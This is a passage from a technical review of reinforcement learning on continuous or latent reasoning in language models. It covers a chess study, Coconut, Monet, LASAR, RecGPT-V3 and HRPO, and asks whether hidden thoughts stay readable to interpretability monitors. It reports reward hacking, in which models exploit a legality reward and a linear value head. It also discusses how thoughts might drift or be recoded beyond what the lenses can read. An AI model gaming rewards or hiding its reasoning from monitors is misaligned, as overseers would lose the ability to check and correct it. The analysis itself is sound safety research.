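In a chess model that Kshirsagar described in July 2026, the thoughts were nearly identical from one board to the next, and replacing them with random vectors barely changed how often the model played a legal move. Both results held before and after reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar ran the same set of interventions on both versions of the model, and a search found no earlier work that had done this. The results suggest that the thoughts carried little information at either stage. They can't show whether readable thoughts would stay readable, because nobody translated this model's thoughts into tokens before reinforcement learning.

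### A curriculum that stopped at four thoughts

Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small matrices to add to them. The training data paired each of 12,002 chess positions with a written explanation and a best move checked by Stockfish, a chess engine. Every explanation had the same five sections: king safety, checks, captures and trades, threats, and improvement.

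After learning to imitate these explanations, the model went through a curriculum like Coconut's, in which each stage replaced one more written section with two thoughts. The model played a legal move on 46% of test positions with two thoughts, 48% with four, and 19% with six. A rule set in advance ended the curriculum when this rate fell below 20%, so reinforcement learning started from the four-thought model.

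That model uses thoughts in place of only two sections, those on king safety and checks. It still writes the other three sections before giving its move, and it can read the board in the prompt throughout. Removing the first two sections did not lower the share of legal moves, so the model may never have needed to encode their content in its thoughts. Removing the section on captures lowered that share sharply. The model apparently relied on that text and did not learn to put its content into thoughts within one stage of training.

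The reward for GRPO depends only on the final move:

- −1 for an illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate
- +1 for correctly identifying checkmate
- exp(−loss / 120) for any other legal move

The loss is the gap between the chosen move and Stockfish's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses half a pawn earns a reward of 0.66, and one that loses two pawns earns 0.19. An earlier version of the reward gave separate points for legality and quality. A model trained on that version earned the legality points while its moves got worse.

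Training ran for 150 steps with four attempts per position and a learning rate of 0.000002. At a rate of 0.000005, the share of legal moves had collapsed. The KL penalty compared the model with a frozen copy of its four-thought starting point. As in Switch, no gradient reached the thoughts.

### Fewer false checkmates

Kshirsagar tested every model on the same 100 positions:

| Model | Legal moves | False checkmate claims | Engine's best move | Legal moves among the other answers |
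|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before RL | 38% | 28 | 9% | 53% |
| Written reasoning, after RL | 52% | 0 | 10% | 52% |
| Four thoughts, before RL | 48% | 19 | 10% | 59% |
| Four thoughts, after RL | 61% | 0 | 9% | 61% |

The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the answers that falsely claimed checkmate and assumes that none of them counted as a legal move. On that assumption, nearly all of the 13-point gain comes from the model no longer making those claims, because when it chose a move, the move was legal about as often as before.

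The false checkmate claims were formulaic. Those made about different boards had an average text similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for ordinary explanations, and often differed only in the piece and square they named. None of the 100 test positions is a real checkmate, so a model that had learned never to output "checkmate" would also score zero false claims. Reinforcement learning may mostly have suppressed one stock response, which wouldn't require better thoughts.

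The gain may also be smaller than 13 points. A second run of the same trained model scored 58%, a change Kshirsagar attributes to small numerical differences, and a larger test on 1,000 positions gave 56.7%, with five false checkmate claims. The study didn't repeat the larger test on the model from before reinforcement learning. In the 58% run, 42 boards had a legal move both before and after reinforcement learning, 16 gained one, and 6 lost one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. On those 42 boards, the median difference in move quality was zero.

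### Nearly the same thoughts on every board

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For each of the four thinking positions, Kshirsagar averaged it over all pairs of the 100 boards:

| Model | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained on chess | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.874 |
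| Written reasoning, before RL | 0.919 | 0.855 | 0.868 | 0.608 | 0.812 |
| Four thoughts, before RL | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Four thoughts, after RL | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

The four thoughts for a single board differ much more from each other, with similarities between 0.31 and 0.64. The model therefore goes through roughly the same four-step sequence whatever the board. The study calls this a fixed scaffold and concludes that the curriculum built it and reinforcement learning did not change it. The first two rows are a weaker comparison because those models had never learned to take a hidden state as input.

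Each row compares thoughts from different boards within one model, so the table doesn't show how much a given board's thought changed after reinforcement learning. Rotating all the thoughts together would leave every number in the table unchanged, as with the geometric measures described earlier. Measuring the similarity between each board's thoughts before and after reinforcement learning would need no further training.

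### What fits in the remaining 0.8%

A cosine of 0.992 still leaves room for information about the board. Suppose each thought is the sum of a common part c, the same for every board, and a specific part s. Suppose also that the specific parts are all the same length and at right angles to c and to each other. The cosine between two thoughts is then

cos = |c|² / (|c|² + |s|²)

If this equals 0.992, the specific part makes up 0.8% of a thought's squared length, so its length is √0.008, or about 9% of the thought's length. For the untrained Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives about 35% of the thought's length. The curriculum's thoughts are therefore much more alike, but they still have a specific part.

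A 9% difference can be easy to read. Suppose the thought is (100, 9, 0) on boards where a knight should move and (100, 0, 9) on boards where a bishop should. Their cosine is 10,000 / 10,081, or 0.992, yet a classifier that ignores the first number can tell them apart every time, and so could the model's next layer. Rounding wouldn't hide the difference either, since the model's 16-bit format changes each number by at most about 0.4%.

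Real thoughts won't divide this neatly, and the parts specific to each board probably overlap when the boards are similar. Subtracting the average thought before computing the similarities would show more clearly how the thoughts vary with the board.

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) shows that a linear probe can distinguish continuous thoughts that are nearly parallel. It compares thoughts in a normal condition with thoughts in an "armed" condition, part of a set-up for producing immoral outputs. The probe worked best at the first thought, where the average cosine between the two conditions was 0.9952. The similarity of the chess thoughts therefore doesn't rule out that they contain something useful. The result doesn't show that they do, because distinguishing two conditions is much easier than reading a chess position.

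A probe could be trained to predict from a thought whether the king is in check, since the thoughts replaced the section on checks. Fitting one probe before reinforcement learning and another after it would show whether the thoughts contain this information and whether training changed it.

### What the Jacobian lens could detect

Kshirsagar fitted a Jacobian lens to the model after reinforcement learning and first tried it on written chess reasoning. About 94% of the time, the lens at layer 28 of 40 gave the piece that the model was about to mention, while the logit lens almost never did. At the thinking positions, the Jacobian lens gave mostly incoherent tokens in the same band of layers, and these tokens were similar from board to board.

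The study argues that this failure is informative because the lens works so well on text from the same model. That success does rule out a faulty lens, but the 94% comes from places where the model was about to write the name of a piece. After its last thought, the model begins the section on captures, so it may be about to write a heading instead. Nobody knows how often the lens would detect a piece that a thought represents for later use.

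The test on text also covered only kings, queens, knights, bishops and pawns. The model splits "rook" into more than one token, and it splits squares and full moves even further, so the basic lens can't name them. A thought about king safety might well consist mostly of squares and lines of attack. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds that the lens misses most of a model's internal features, and that a model can carry out well-practised computations without the features the lens does read. So a blank reading is weak evidence that a thought is empty.

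Kshirsagar also applied the logit lens to the middle layers at the thinking positions, but the model feeds back its last hidden state. The study includes no logit-lens reading of that final vector, though such readings recovered numbers from Coconut and CODI. In another experiment, the program sampled tokens at the thinking positions in proportion to their probabilities and almost always picked the most probable one, so the logit lens would probably have found one dominant token per thought. In Switch, the dominant token was the one that closes the latent block. Here it could be a similar formatting token, but Kshirsagar doesn't name it.

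The study fitted and applied the lens only after reinforcement learning, so it compares similarity before and after, but not tokens. The high similarity before reinforcement learning makes it likely that the thoughts were unreadable from the start, but the lens results alone can't establish this.

### Replacing the thoughts before and after

Kshirsagar then tested whether the model needed its thoughts, using six conditions. The table gives the share of legal moves in each, on 100 positions unless stated otherwise:

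| At the four thinking positions | Before RL | After RL | After RL, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One average thought, repeated | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of a normal length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

The average thought came from 30 other boards, so repeating it at all four positions removes both the board-specific content and the usual four-step sequence. Random vectors preserve only the thoughts' normal length. Neither replacement measurably reduced legality, before or after reinforcement learning. The model therefore seems to need neither the four-step sequence nor the board information in its thoughts to produce legal moves.

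Legality is a coarse measure, however, because a model can switch from one legal move to another. Random vectors changed the chosen move on 18% of boards before reinforcement learning and on 9% after it. The study interprets this as greater stability. But reinforcement learning could also have weakened the thoughts' already slight influence on the move, so that the model bypassed them more than before. Some moves would have changed anyway, since two runs of the same model with its own thoughts gave 61% and 58% legal moves. Repeating the unmodified run several times for both versions would show how much of the change the random vectors caused.

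The main evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more robust comes from the all-zero input, with which the model kept 2% of its normal legality before reinforcement learning and 16% after. This was the only condition where the share kept differed significantly between the two versions. But the absolute losses were similar, at 47 and 49 boards. An all-zero input also never occurs in normal use, so tolerating it better may have little practical value.

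The larger test suggests that zeros mainly disrupt the format of the answer. With zeros, only 19.0% of answers contained a move that the program could read, but 59% of those moves were legal, about the same as normal. With padding tokens, 83.3% of answers were readable, and 55% of the readable moves were legal. The readable answers may come from easier boards, so this doesn't prove the model's chess was unaffected. Still, some of the added robustness could just be the model getting better at finishing an answer after a strange input. The study doesn't report how many answers were readable under zeros before reinforcement learning.

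In the larger test, removing the thinking positions lowered legality by 2.0 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.021. Kshirsagar counts this as significant, but it would not meet the 0.01 threshold that the study used elsewhere to correct for testing five conditions. The extra positions may help a little, but any benefit to legality from the content of the thoughts is too small for this test to detect.

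### Rewarding sampled thoughts

In the main run, the reward did not directly influence the thoughts, so Kshirsagar also tried a version in which it did, using a sampling method adapted from SofT-GRPO. At each thinking position, the program adds random noise to the scores of the model's 20 most likely tokens, picks the token with the highest result and uses its embedding as the next input. During the update, gradients flow through the probabilities behind that choice, so training can make tokens that lead to better moves more likely.

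Legality rose from 44% to 50% over 150 steps, and false checkmate claims fell from 26% to 15%. Both results were worse than in the main run. Here too, the fall in false claims could explain the rise in legality, since about 59% of the other answers were legal both at the start and at the end.

The study presents this as further evidence that the content of the thoughts doesn't help, but acknowledges that the gradient is a biased approximation, so the method may be harder to train. The model was also at a disadvantage because it had learned to take hidden states as input and was now given token embeddings. That change alone lowered legality from 48% to 44% before any reinforcement learning.

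These sampled thoughts are ordinary tokens, so they can be read without a lens. Listing them at the first and last steps would have shown whether the reward made them more relevant to the board, but the study reports only how well the model played.

### How far the weights moved

Kshirsagar also compared 280 weight matrices across 40 layers before and after the main run. Measured by squared size, 86.2% of the change was in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each position separately. The remaining 13.8% was in attention, which moves information between positions. One kind of feed-forward matrix, the gate projection, accounted for 56.5% of the total change.

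Within each matrix, the change was concentrated in a few directions. The study measures this with the effective rank:

effective rank = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the squared change in direction i. The effective rank ranges from 1, when one direction holds all of the squared change, to 32, when 32 directions share it equally. The average effective rank was 2.5. In the matrix that changed most, which is in layer 19, a single direction held 89% of the squared change.

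The changes were also very small. The largest, in a matrix with about 89 million entries, had a size of 0.0437 by the measure used in the earlier rotation example. If a typical entry is around 0.02, a reasonable guess for a model like this, the matrix has a size of about 190, so it changed by roughly 0.02%. By the earlier calculation, that could rotate a whole space of thoughts by only about a hundredth of a degree.

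Small changes can add up over many layers, and these were enough to eliminate most false checkmate claims. But a large rotation of the thoughts seems very unlikely in this run. If a readout had worked before reinforcement learning, it would probably still have worked afterwards. This inference is based on the size of the update and may not hold for longer training or higher learning rates. The evidence comes from one training run of one model, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

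We can't tell what the changes do from where they occur. Kshirsagar proposes adding the main directions of change to the earlier model to see whether it then makes legal moves more often. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the internals of small text-based models before and after GRPO on tic-tac-toe. It found that training neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, but changed which features dominated the middle layers. The models improved by relying more on cues in the prompt. Something similar could have happened in the chess model, which always has the board in its prompt, though the tic-tac-toe models had no continuous thoughts.

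### The dispute with Switch

Altering Switch's thoughts did damage in the same order. Replacing them with zeros did the most, removing them did less, and replacing them with random vectors did the least. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that the thoughts are functionally important. Kshirsagar concludes nearly the opposite, that the chess model doesn't depend on the content of its thoughts.

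Kshirsagar points to one numerical difference that might justify the disagreement. Random vectors lowered Switch's accuracy somewhat but did not measurably lower the chess model's. However, the Switch figure covers only problems that the model had already solved, while the chess figure covers all boards, where new successes can offset new failures.

The larger chess test lets us apply Switch's rule. With its own thoughts, the model played a legal move on 567 of the 1,000 boards. On those 567 boards, it still played a legal move 94% of the time when the thoughts were replaced with random vectors, 92% when the thought positions were removed, and 20% when the thoughts were replaced with zeros. For Switch, the figures are 90.5%, 81.0% and 33.3%. Switch's subset was probably so small that the differences between the two models for random vectors and removal could easily be chance. The models may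 behave much more alike than either paper's conclusion implies.

In the other argument, about the readouts, Kshirsagar considers a calibrated lens's failure stronger evidence than Switch's few suggestive tokens. That is a fair criticism of the positive claim about Switch, but it doesn't show that the chess thoughts are empty, because the lens was calibrated on written text and can't name most of what a chess thought might contain.

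In both cases, the random-vector results support Kshirsagar's position on whether the models use the content of the thoughts. The study also suggests that latent reasoning helps mainly by shaping the weights during training. Testing that would require a control like the pause-token model that Aswal and colleagues used. If a pause-token model gained just as much from the same GRPO run, continuous thoughts would have had no special benefit even during training.

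Neither paper swapped in thoughts from a different problem, which would supply wrong information instead of none. If Yang and colleagues are right about Switch, the swapped thoughts should do more harm than random vectors and pull answers towards those of the other problem. If Kshirsagar's interpretation also applies to Switch, the swapped thoughts should work about as well as the model's own. In chess, the two boards should have the same legal moves, so that a pull towards the other board's move wouldn't just show up as an illegal move.

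*CALR* (2026), a study of continuous reasoning in arithmetic, includes such swaps and adds a useful control in which the model computes its thoughts from the original question but answers without access to it. The chess model could similarly compute its thoughts from the board and then choose a move without it. If its own thoughts led to more legal moves than another board's thoughts, they would have to contain usable information that the model doesn't normally need because the board is in the prompt. Running both tests before and after GRPO, with a probe fitted to the same thoughts each time, would show whether the thoughts were empty or the model was bypassing them, and whether reinforcement learning had changed that.

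## Reinforcement learning on hidden-state thoughts that were never read out

Several groups have applied reinforcement learning to hidden-state thoughts and reported how well the models performed, but not what the thoughts decoded to, so their results can't show whether the thoughts stayed readable. The experiments still give some idea of how strongly the reward acted on the thoughts, and a few add something to the training that should limit drift.

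### GRPO after Coconut's curriculum

Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) ran the simplest version of the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to write out solutions to 300,000 grade-school word problems. They then trained a copy with Coconut's curriculum on the same problems until six thoughts had replaced all the written steps. Finally, they trained both models with GRPO on the same 10,000 harder problems.

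As in Switch, GRPO skips the thoughts and scores only the written tokens. Each model made four attempts at every test problem:

| Model | GSM8K, average | GSM8K, any of four correct | MATH-500, average | MATH-500, any of four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before RL | 62.6% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% |
| Written reasoning, after GRPO | 72.6% | 82.5% | 38.7% | 50.0% |
| Coconut, before RL | 22.6% | 29.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
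| Coconut, after GRPO | 21.8% | 24.1% | 9.2% | 14.0% |
| Coconut, after value-model training | 22.7% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 13.2% |

GRPO improved the text model a great deal but barely improved the Coconut model, which gave about 14 more correct answers out of 2,000 on MATH-500.

Özeren and Assenmacher offer two explanations. The Coconut model writes nothing before its answer, so GRPO has no intermediate tokens to reinforce. GRPO also tends to help text models by making them reason for longer, but the number of thoughts here was fixed. More thoughts would probably not have helped. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy on GSM8K was between 22.2% and 23% with 2, 4, 6 or 16 thoughts, and fell to 2.7% with 64. Since two thoughts worked about as well as six, the model may already have been bypassing most of its thoughts.

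A third explanation is that the model rarely got a useful reward. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails, and before GRPO the Coconut model failed all four attempts on 87.6% of MATH-500 problems. If the training problems were about as hard, perhaps only one or two thousand of the 10,000 provided any signal, even with eight attempts each. The reward for correct formatting didn't help, because the model's answers already had the right format every time. *Beyond Imitation* avoided this problem by setting aside a fifth of its grade-school training set for reinforcement learning, so its model trained on problems it could often solve. That model improved, although its reward and its sampling of thoughts were also different.

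The two GRPO runs also differed in their KL penalty. The Coconut model trained with a coefficient of 0.64, a strong penalty for moving away from its starting point, while the text model had no KL penalty. This difference could explain some of the gap between their gains.

### Scoring the thoughts with a value model

Özeren and Assenmacher then tried to reward the thoughts directly. They had the Coconut model answer 20,000 problems, recorded its thoughts, and trained a linear layer called a value head to predict from a thought h whether the answer would be correct:

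v(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Next, they held w and b fixed while updating the model to produce thoughts with higher predicted values. After each update, they refitted the value head to the true results to keep its predictions accurate as the thoughts changed.

Training was unstable, and accuracy did not improve. The model and the value head were each learning from something the other kept changing. When Özeren and Assenmacher froze the value head for the whole run, training became smooth and the predicted values rose steadily, but accuracy still did not improve. They attribute this partly to the frozen head going out of date and partly to reward hacking, in which the model learned to get higher predicted values from the head instead of solving more problems.

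A linear value head is especially easy to exploit because moving h in the direction of w raises v(h) fastest, and that direction is the same for every thought on every problem. Suppose w is (1, 0), b is 0, and the thought is (−1, 2). The predicted chance of a correct answer is 27%. Adding 3 to the first number raises that chance to 88% without changing the second number, which might hold the intermediate result.

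A shift like this could also make the logit lens misleading. Adding c × w to every thought adds c × Ww to the token scores, where W is the output layer. The same tokens would rise on every problem, and a large enough shift would fill the top of the list with them. The thoughts would look empty, though subtracting the average thought would recover their content. Özeren and Assenmacher didn't check for this, so it is only a prediction from the form of the value head.

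Before any reinforcement learning, the value head was good at ranking thoughts that led to correct answers above those that didn't, so the thoughts carried some information about the problem. That information may have been no more than what kind of problem it was or how hard it looked.

### Null and positive results from looped models

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports a similar null result for its Ouro models. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers produced no significant improvement over the supervised model. Unlike Coconut, Ouro runs each position through the same stack of layers several times and then writes an ordinary token. This gives GRPO plenty of token probabilities to work with, so the lack of them that hampers GRPO in Coconut can't explain Ouro's result.

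*LSRL* trains Huginn, another looped model, by decoding the hidden state after each loop into a partial solution, having GPT-4.1-nano grade it, and rewarding the model at every loop. With only 500 training problems, it reports GSM8K accuracy 4.27 percentage points above the supervised baseline. Like the coherence bonus in *Beyond Imitation*, this reward depends on the decoded text, so it encourages the model to keep its states decodable, which an outcome reward does not.

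### What an unchanged score leaves open

The thoughts may change a lot during training even if accuracy doesn't. Every answer would stay the same if later layers undid a rotation of the thoughts, or if the model didn't use the thoughts that changed. In either case, a readout could fail. Training may also have barely moved the thoughts, in which case a readout would keep working.

The third case seems most likely for the Coconut model's GRPO run. With 32 questions per update, 10,000 questions give about 310 updates. The learning rate peaked at 0.000005 and then declined. Each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so a weight could move by about 0.0009 over the whole run if every update pushed it the same way. That is about 4% of a typical weight of 0.02, the size assumed earlier for the chess model. Updates usually partly cancel, and if their directions were random, the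 change would be closer to 0.3%.

By the earlier calculation, a 4% change could rotate the whole space by at most just over 2 degrees. That is far too little to make the lens give wrong readings, but the change could still scramble one particular pair of numbers.

After GRPO, the share of GSM8K problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts fell from 29.9% to 24.1%, while average accuracy hardly changed. The model's four attempts had become more alike. All four follow the same six thoughts, so the lost variety was in how the model chose the written answer. GRPO could have reduced that variety without changing the thoughts.

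In an example from Özeren and Assenmacher, the Coconut model was asked how many divisors 196 has. It answered 14 before reinforcement learning, after GRPO and after value-model training, though the correct answer is nine. We can learn little about the model's thoughts from such answers alone, and Özeren and Assenmacher note that working out how the thoughts had changed would take separate interpretability studies.

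Higher accuracy also doesn't show that reinforcement learning trained the thoughts directly. Switch and the chess model both scored higher after GRPO even though no gradient reached their thoughts.

### Visual thoughts in Monet and LanteRn

Some vision-language models use hidden-state thoughts to represent parts of an image. These thoughts don't correspond to written steps, so the logit lens may not be the right way to read them. The methods for training them could still be applied to Coconut.

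Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose thoughts replace helpful extra images, such as an enlarged crop or a diagram with a line drawn on it. They developed a variant of GRPO called VLPO, which estimates a probability for each thought. It records the thought h_old during sampling and compares it with the thought h_new that the updated model would produce in the same context. GRPO's probability ratio for the thought then becomes

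ratio = exp(−‖h_old − h_new‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant. Wang and colleagues explain that a positive advantage pulls the model's thoughts towards ones that led to correct answers.

In practice, the pull may mostly hold thoughts in place. The formula adds no noise to the recorded thought, so at the start of an update h_old and h_new should be identical, which makes the ratio 1, its maximum. A positive advantage can draw the thought back only if other changes to the weights have moved it. A negative advantage rewards moving the thought away until clipping removes the incentive, which happens at a distance of about 0.67σ from the recorded thought if clipping starts at a ratio of 0.8.

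VLPO should therefore limit how far successful thoughts drift within an update. It can't prevent slow drift over many updates, because each round of sampling records the thoughts again.

VLPO improved accuracy on all five of Monet's benchmarks. The largest gain was from 30.5% to 35.0% on VisualPuzzles, a set of abstract puzzles unlike the training data. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on three benchmarks and lowered it on two. Some of the differences are only a few questions, as on V*, a visual search test with 191 questions, where VLPO gained two and GRPO lost four. Wang and colleagues also picked the best of four options for the number of thoughts at test time, which could produce small gains by itself.

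Wang and colleagues then varied the number of thoughts at test time, including turning them off. The GRPO model did as well as the supervised model or better without thoughts, but usually did worse with them. They conclude that GRPO mainly strengthens reasoning in text. That explains the result without thoughts, but if the thoughts had stayed equally useful, the GRPO model should have kept its advantage with them. GRPO may have made the thoughts less useful, or changed the text reasoning so that it worked less well with them. Swapping thoughts between the two models in the same context would help separate these explanations.

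LanteRn, the vision-language model from Viveiros and colleagues that replays recorded thoughts to contain drift, also scored higher after reinforcement learning. They take this as support for their idea that the reward makes the thoughts more useful for the task. They compared LanteRn with a control that had the same training data but used ordinary text tokens in place of thoughts. On two parts of a visual perception benchmark called Blink, the scores were:

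| Model | Locating objects | Relative position |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Text-only control, before RL | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Text-only control, after RL | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Eight thoughts, before RL | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eight thoughts, after RL | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The largest highlighted gain is on relative position, where the score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. But the control reached almost the same score without continuous thoughts, and both models only returned to about the original model's score. On locating objects, the model with thoughts led the control by 0.07 both before and after reinforcement learning. These scores give little reason to think the thoughts themselves changed.

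The reward also weighted correct formatting as heavily as a correct answer, and the format includes a block of thoughts, so the model would keep producing thoughts whether or not they helped.

Viveiros and colleagues leave the analysis of the thoughts to future work, but they could measure how the thoughts change by calculating the distance penalty from their supervised stage before and after reinforcement learning. An increase would show that the thoughts had moved away from the image, but not whether they had become more useful.

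### LASAR's anchor on the last thought

A more direct way to prevent drift is to keep pulling the thoughts towards the hidden states of written reasoning. *LASAR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that recommends products. The model takes a customer's purchase history as input, reasons in hidden states as Coconut does, and outputs a short code for the next product.

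For supervised training, GPT-5 writes out the reasoning for each example. A program divides the text into segments, and the model encodes each one. The hidden state at the end of a segment becomes the anchor for the corresponding thought. The loss compares the two after applying softmax to each:

L = average of ½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)], where p = softmax(thought) and q = softmax(anchor)

Here softmax runs over the numbers in the vectors, not over token scores. If a thought and its anchor are both (2, 0), the loss is zero. Rotating the thought to (0, 2) raises the loss to 1.52. Because Chen and colleagues compute the anchors in advance, the model can't avoid this loss by rotating everything together. A KL penalty on the text alone doesn't prevent such a rotation.

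During reinforcement learning, the model chooses how many thoughts to use, from one to eight, so the thoughts no longer line up with the segments. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the step-by-step comparison and anchor only the last thought to the last segment, which leaves the earlier thoughts free to drift.

This also changes what some thoughts are trained to represent. Suppose the written reasoning has three segments. Supervised training matches the second thought to the second segment. If the model later uses only two thoughts, the anchor pulls the second one towards the third segment. A readout scored against the second segment would then count as a failure, even if the thought were readable.

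Chen and colleagues tested the anchor and the learned number of thoughts on Amazon's beauty products. NDCG@10 is a ranking score that is higher when the customer's actual next purchase is nearer the top of the ten recommendations.

| Model after RL | NDCG@10 | Purchase among top ten | Average number of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 0.0295 | 5.42% | None |
| Thoughts, no anchor | 0.0287 | 5.33% | 3.59 |
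| Last thought anchored | 0.0294 | 5.43% | 4.20 |
| Last thought anchored, learned number of thoughts | 0.0303 | 5.63% | 2.47 |

They interpret the drop in the second row as drift and the recovery in the third as the anchor correcting it. But the differences are small. The dataset has 22,363 customers, so about 22 more of them got a correct recommendation with the anchor, which could easily be chance. The scores also don't measure drift. Thoughts that hadn't moved at all during reinforcement learning could still lower the score by disrupting the recommendation.

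The supervised ablation also casts doubt on whether thoughts that are more like text lead to better recommendations. Adding thoughts with no anchors left NDCG@10 almost unchanged, at 0.0278 compared with 0.0277 without thoughts. Anchoring with the softmax comparison raised it to 0.0285, but penalising the squared distance to the same anchors lowered it to 0.0245, and cosine similarity gave 0.0277. If closeness to written reasoning helped, all three methods should have helped to some degree, although the squared-distance penalty may simply have had too much weight.

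Even a thought that matched its anchor exactly might not decode to the reasoning in its segment. A language model's last hidden state is trained to predict the next token, so the state at the end of a segment would tend to decode to the start of the text that follows. A probe might still recover the segment's content. LASAR's anchor could therefore keep a thought in a stable and familiar form without making it readable through the logit lens.

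### RecGPT-V3 and its readable explanations

Compressed reasoning is already in commercial use. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2026) describes a recommendation system running on the homepage of the shopping platform Taobao. The system's written reasoning averaged about 3,000 tokens per recommendation, which was too slow for hundreds of millions of daily users. RecGPT-V3 replaces it with about 15 learned latent tokens, a 200-fold reduction.

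Millions of people use this system, and the RecGPT Team says that its latent tokens can be decoded into a readable explanation when someone wants one. But the abstract and introduction give no figure for the explanations' accuracy and mention no comparison of the explanations before and after post-training. They also don't report whether the recommendations depend on the content that the explanations describe.

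In live tests, the new version raised the click rate by 1.00% and the value of goods sold by 3.97% compared with the previous version. It also changed how the system remembers customers and represents products, so the gains don't isolate the effect of the latent tokens, and they don't show whether those tokens are readable.

Fluent explanations would not be enough evidence either. If the decoder also receives the customer's history, it could write "this customer has just bought running shoes and may want socks" without using the latent tokens. A better test would give it one customer's history and another customer's latent tokens. If the explanation matched the history, the latent tokens would be contributing little to it. If it matched the latent tokens, they would contain readable information, and swapping them in the recommender would show whether the recommendations used that information.

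## Hybrid and mixture methods that build thoughts from token embeddings

A mixture thought is a weighted average of token embeddings, so anyone who saves the weights can see which tokens went into it, before and after reinforcement learning, without a lens. Several groups have improved the accuracy of such models by training them with rewards. But knowing the tokens helps a monitor only if they keep their usual meanings, and the evidence on that is mostly a few printed examples.

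### A mixture of two numbers

Carmen's puzzle problem can start with either of two products, 3 × 10 = 30 or 8 × 5 = 40. Suppose a model gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%. An ordinary model would pick one of them. A mixture model feeds in

0.6 × e("30") + 0.4 × e("40")

The weights show exactly how the program made this vector, but not what it means. The model could produce the same weights because it is considering both first steps, because it is unsure what 3 × 10 is, or because it learned during training to use this blend as a signal for something unrelated, such as "add the next two numbers".

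The vector therefore decodes to tokens by construction, but that doesn't show that the model uses those tokens with their ordinary meanings. One could test this by replacing "30" with "50" in the mixture and checking whether the model's answer changes from 70 to 90.

Saving only the vector could also leave it unclear which tokens were mixed. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SofT-GRPO* that a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so different mixtures can produce the same vector. For example, if e("30") is (1, 0), e("40") is (0, 1) and e("35") is (0.5, 0.5), the next layer receives the same input from an even mixture of "30" and "40" as from "35" alone. This is probably a minor problem in practice. SofT-GRPO mixes at most five tokens during training, in a space with over a thousand dimensions, so exact matches should be very rare.

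The tokens should also keep some of their meaning because the model uses the same embeddings for the question. If training changed what e("30") does at every position, the model would misread every question containing a 30. Hidden-state thoughts lack this constraint. The model could still learn to treat the same vector differently at thinking positions, so the shared embeddings limit recoding but don't rule it out.

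### How HRPO blends a token with a mixture

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HRPO (hybrid reasoning policy optimization), which keeps an ordinary written chain of thought and adds a mixture to each token. At every thinking step, the program does three things:

1. It samples a token from the model's output distribution, as in ordinary text generation.
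2. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and rescales the result.
3. It blends the sampled token's embedding with this average and feeds the blend back in as the next input.

A learned gate sets the proportions:

m = Σ pⱼ eⱼ / ‖p‖

next input = a × e(token) + √(1 − a²) × (i × m)

a = exp(−c × softplus(Λ) × r)

Here m is the rescaled average. The gates r and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the sampled token's embedding. Λ is a learned parameter, and c is fixed at 8. Because softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is always positive, a lies between 0 and 1.

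Training starts with a close to 1, so that the input is nearly the plain token. The weight on the mixture grows quickly as a falls:

- For a = 0.99, it is √(1 − 0.9801) = 0.14.
- For a = 0.95, it is √(1 − 0.9025) = 0.31.

The gate i then shrinks the mixture again. If i is 0.5, roughly its expected starting value, the effective weights are 0.07 and 0.16.

In the example with "30" at 60% and "40" at 40%, dividing by ‖p‖ turns the weights into 0.83 and 0.55. If the model samples "30", with a = 0.95 and i = 0.5, the next input is about 1.08 × e("30") + 0.09 × e("40"). The printed text shows only "30", but the input also contains "40" at about one-twelfth the weight of "30". When the model is nearly certain of its next token, the mixture mostly repeats the sampled token, so the latent part can add much only when the model is uncertain.

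These calculations treat each gate as a single number, but in HRPO each gate has a separate value for each coordinate of the vector. The gates can scale some coordinates of the mixture more than others, so the result is generally no longer a weighted average of embeddings. The program can still print the mixture's probabilities, but the model receives a distorted version of that mixture.

Each token HRPO samples has a probability, which GRPO needs and hidden-state thoughts lack. HRPO can therefore reinforce these tokens much as GRPO does, rewarding only correct answers. This also trains the gates, because the blended input affects the probabilities of later tokens.

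HRPO also includes a KL penalty against a reference model that receives only the sampled tokens, without the mixtures. The penalty therefore discourages the trained model from writing text to which an ordinary model would assign low probability. This should help keep the printed text looking normal, although the penalty is weak, with a coefficient of 0.005.

### HRPO's scores and its growing latent share

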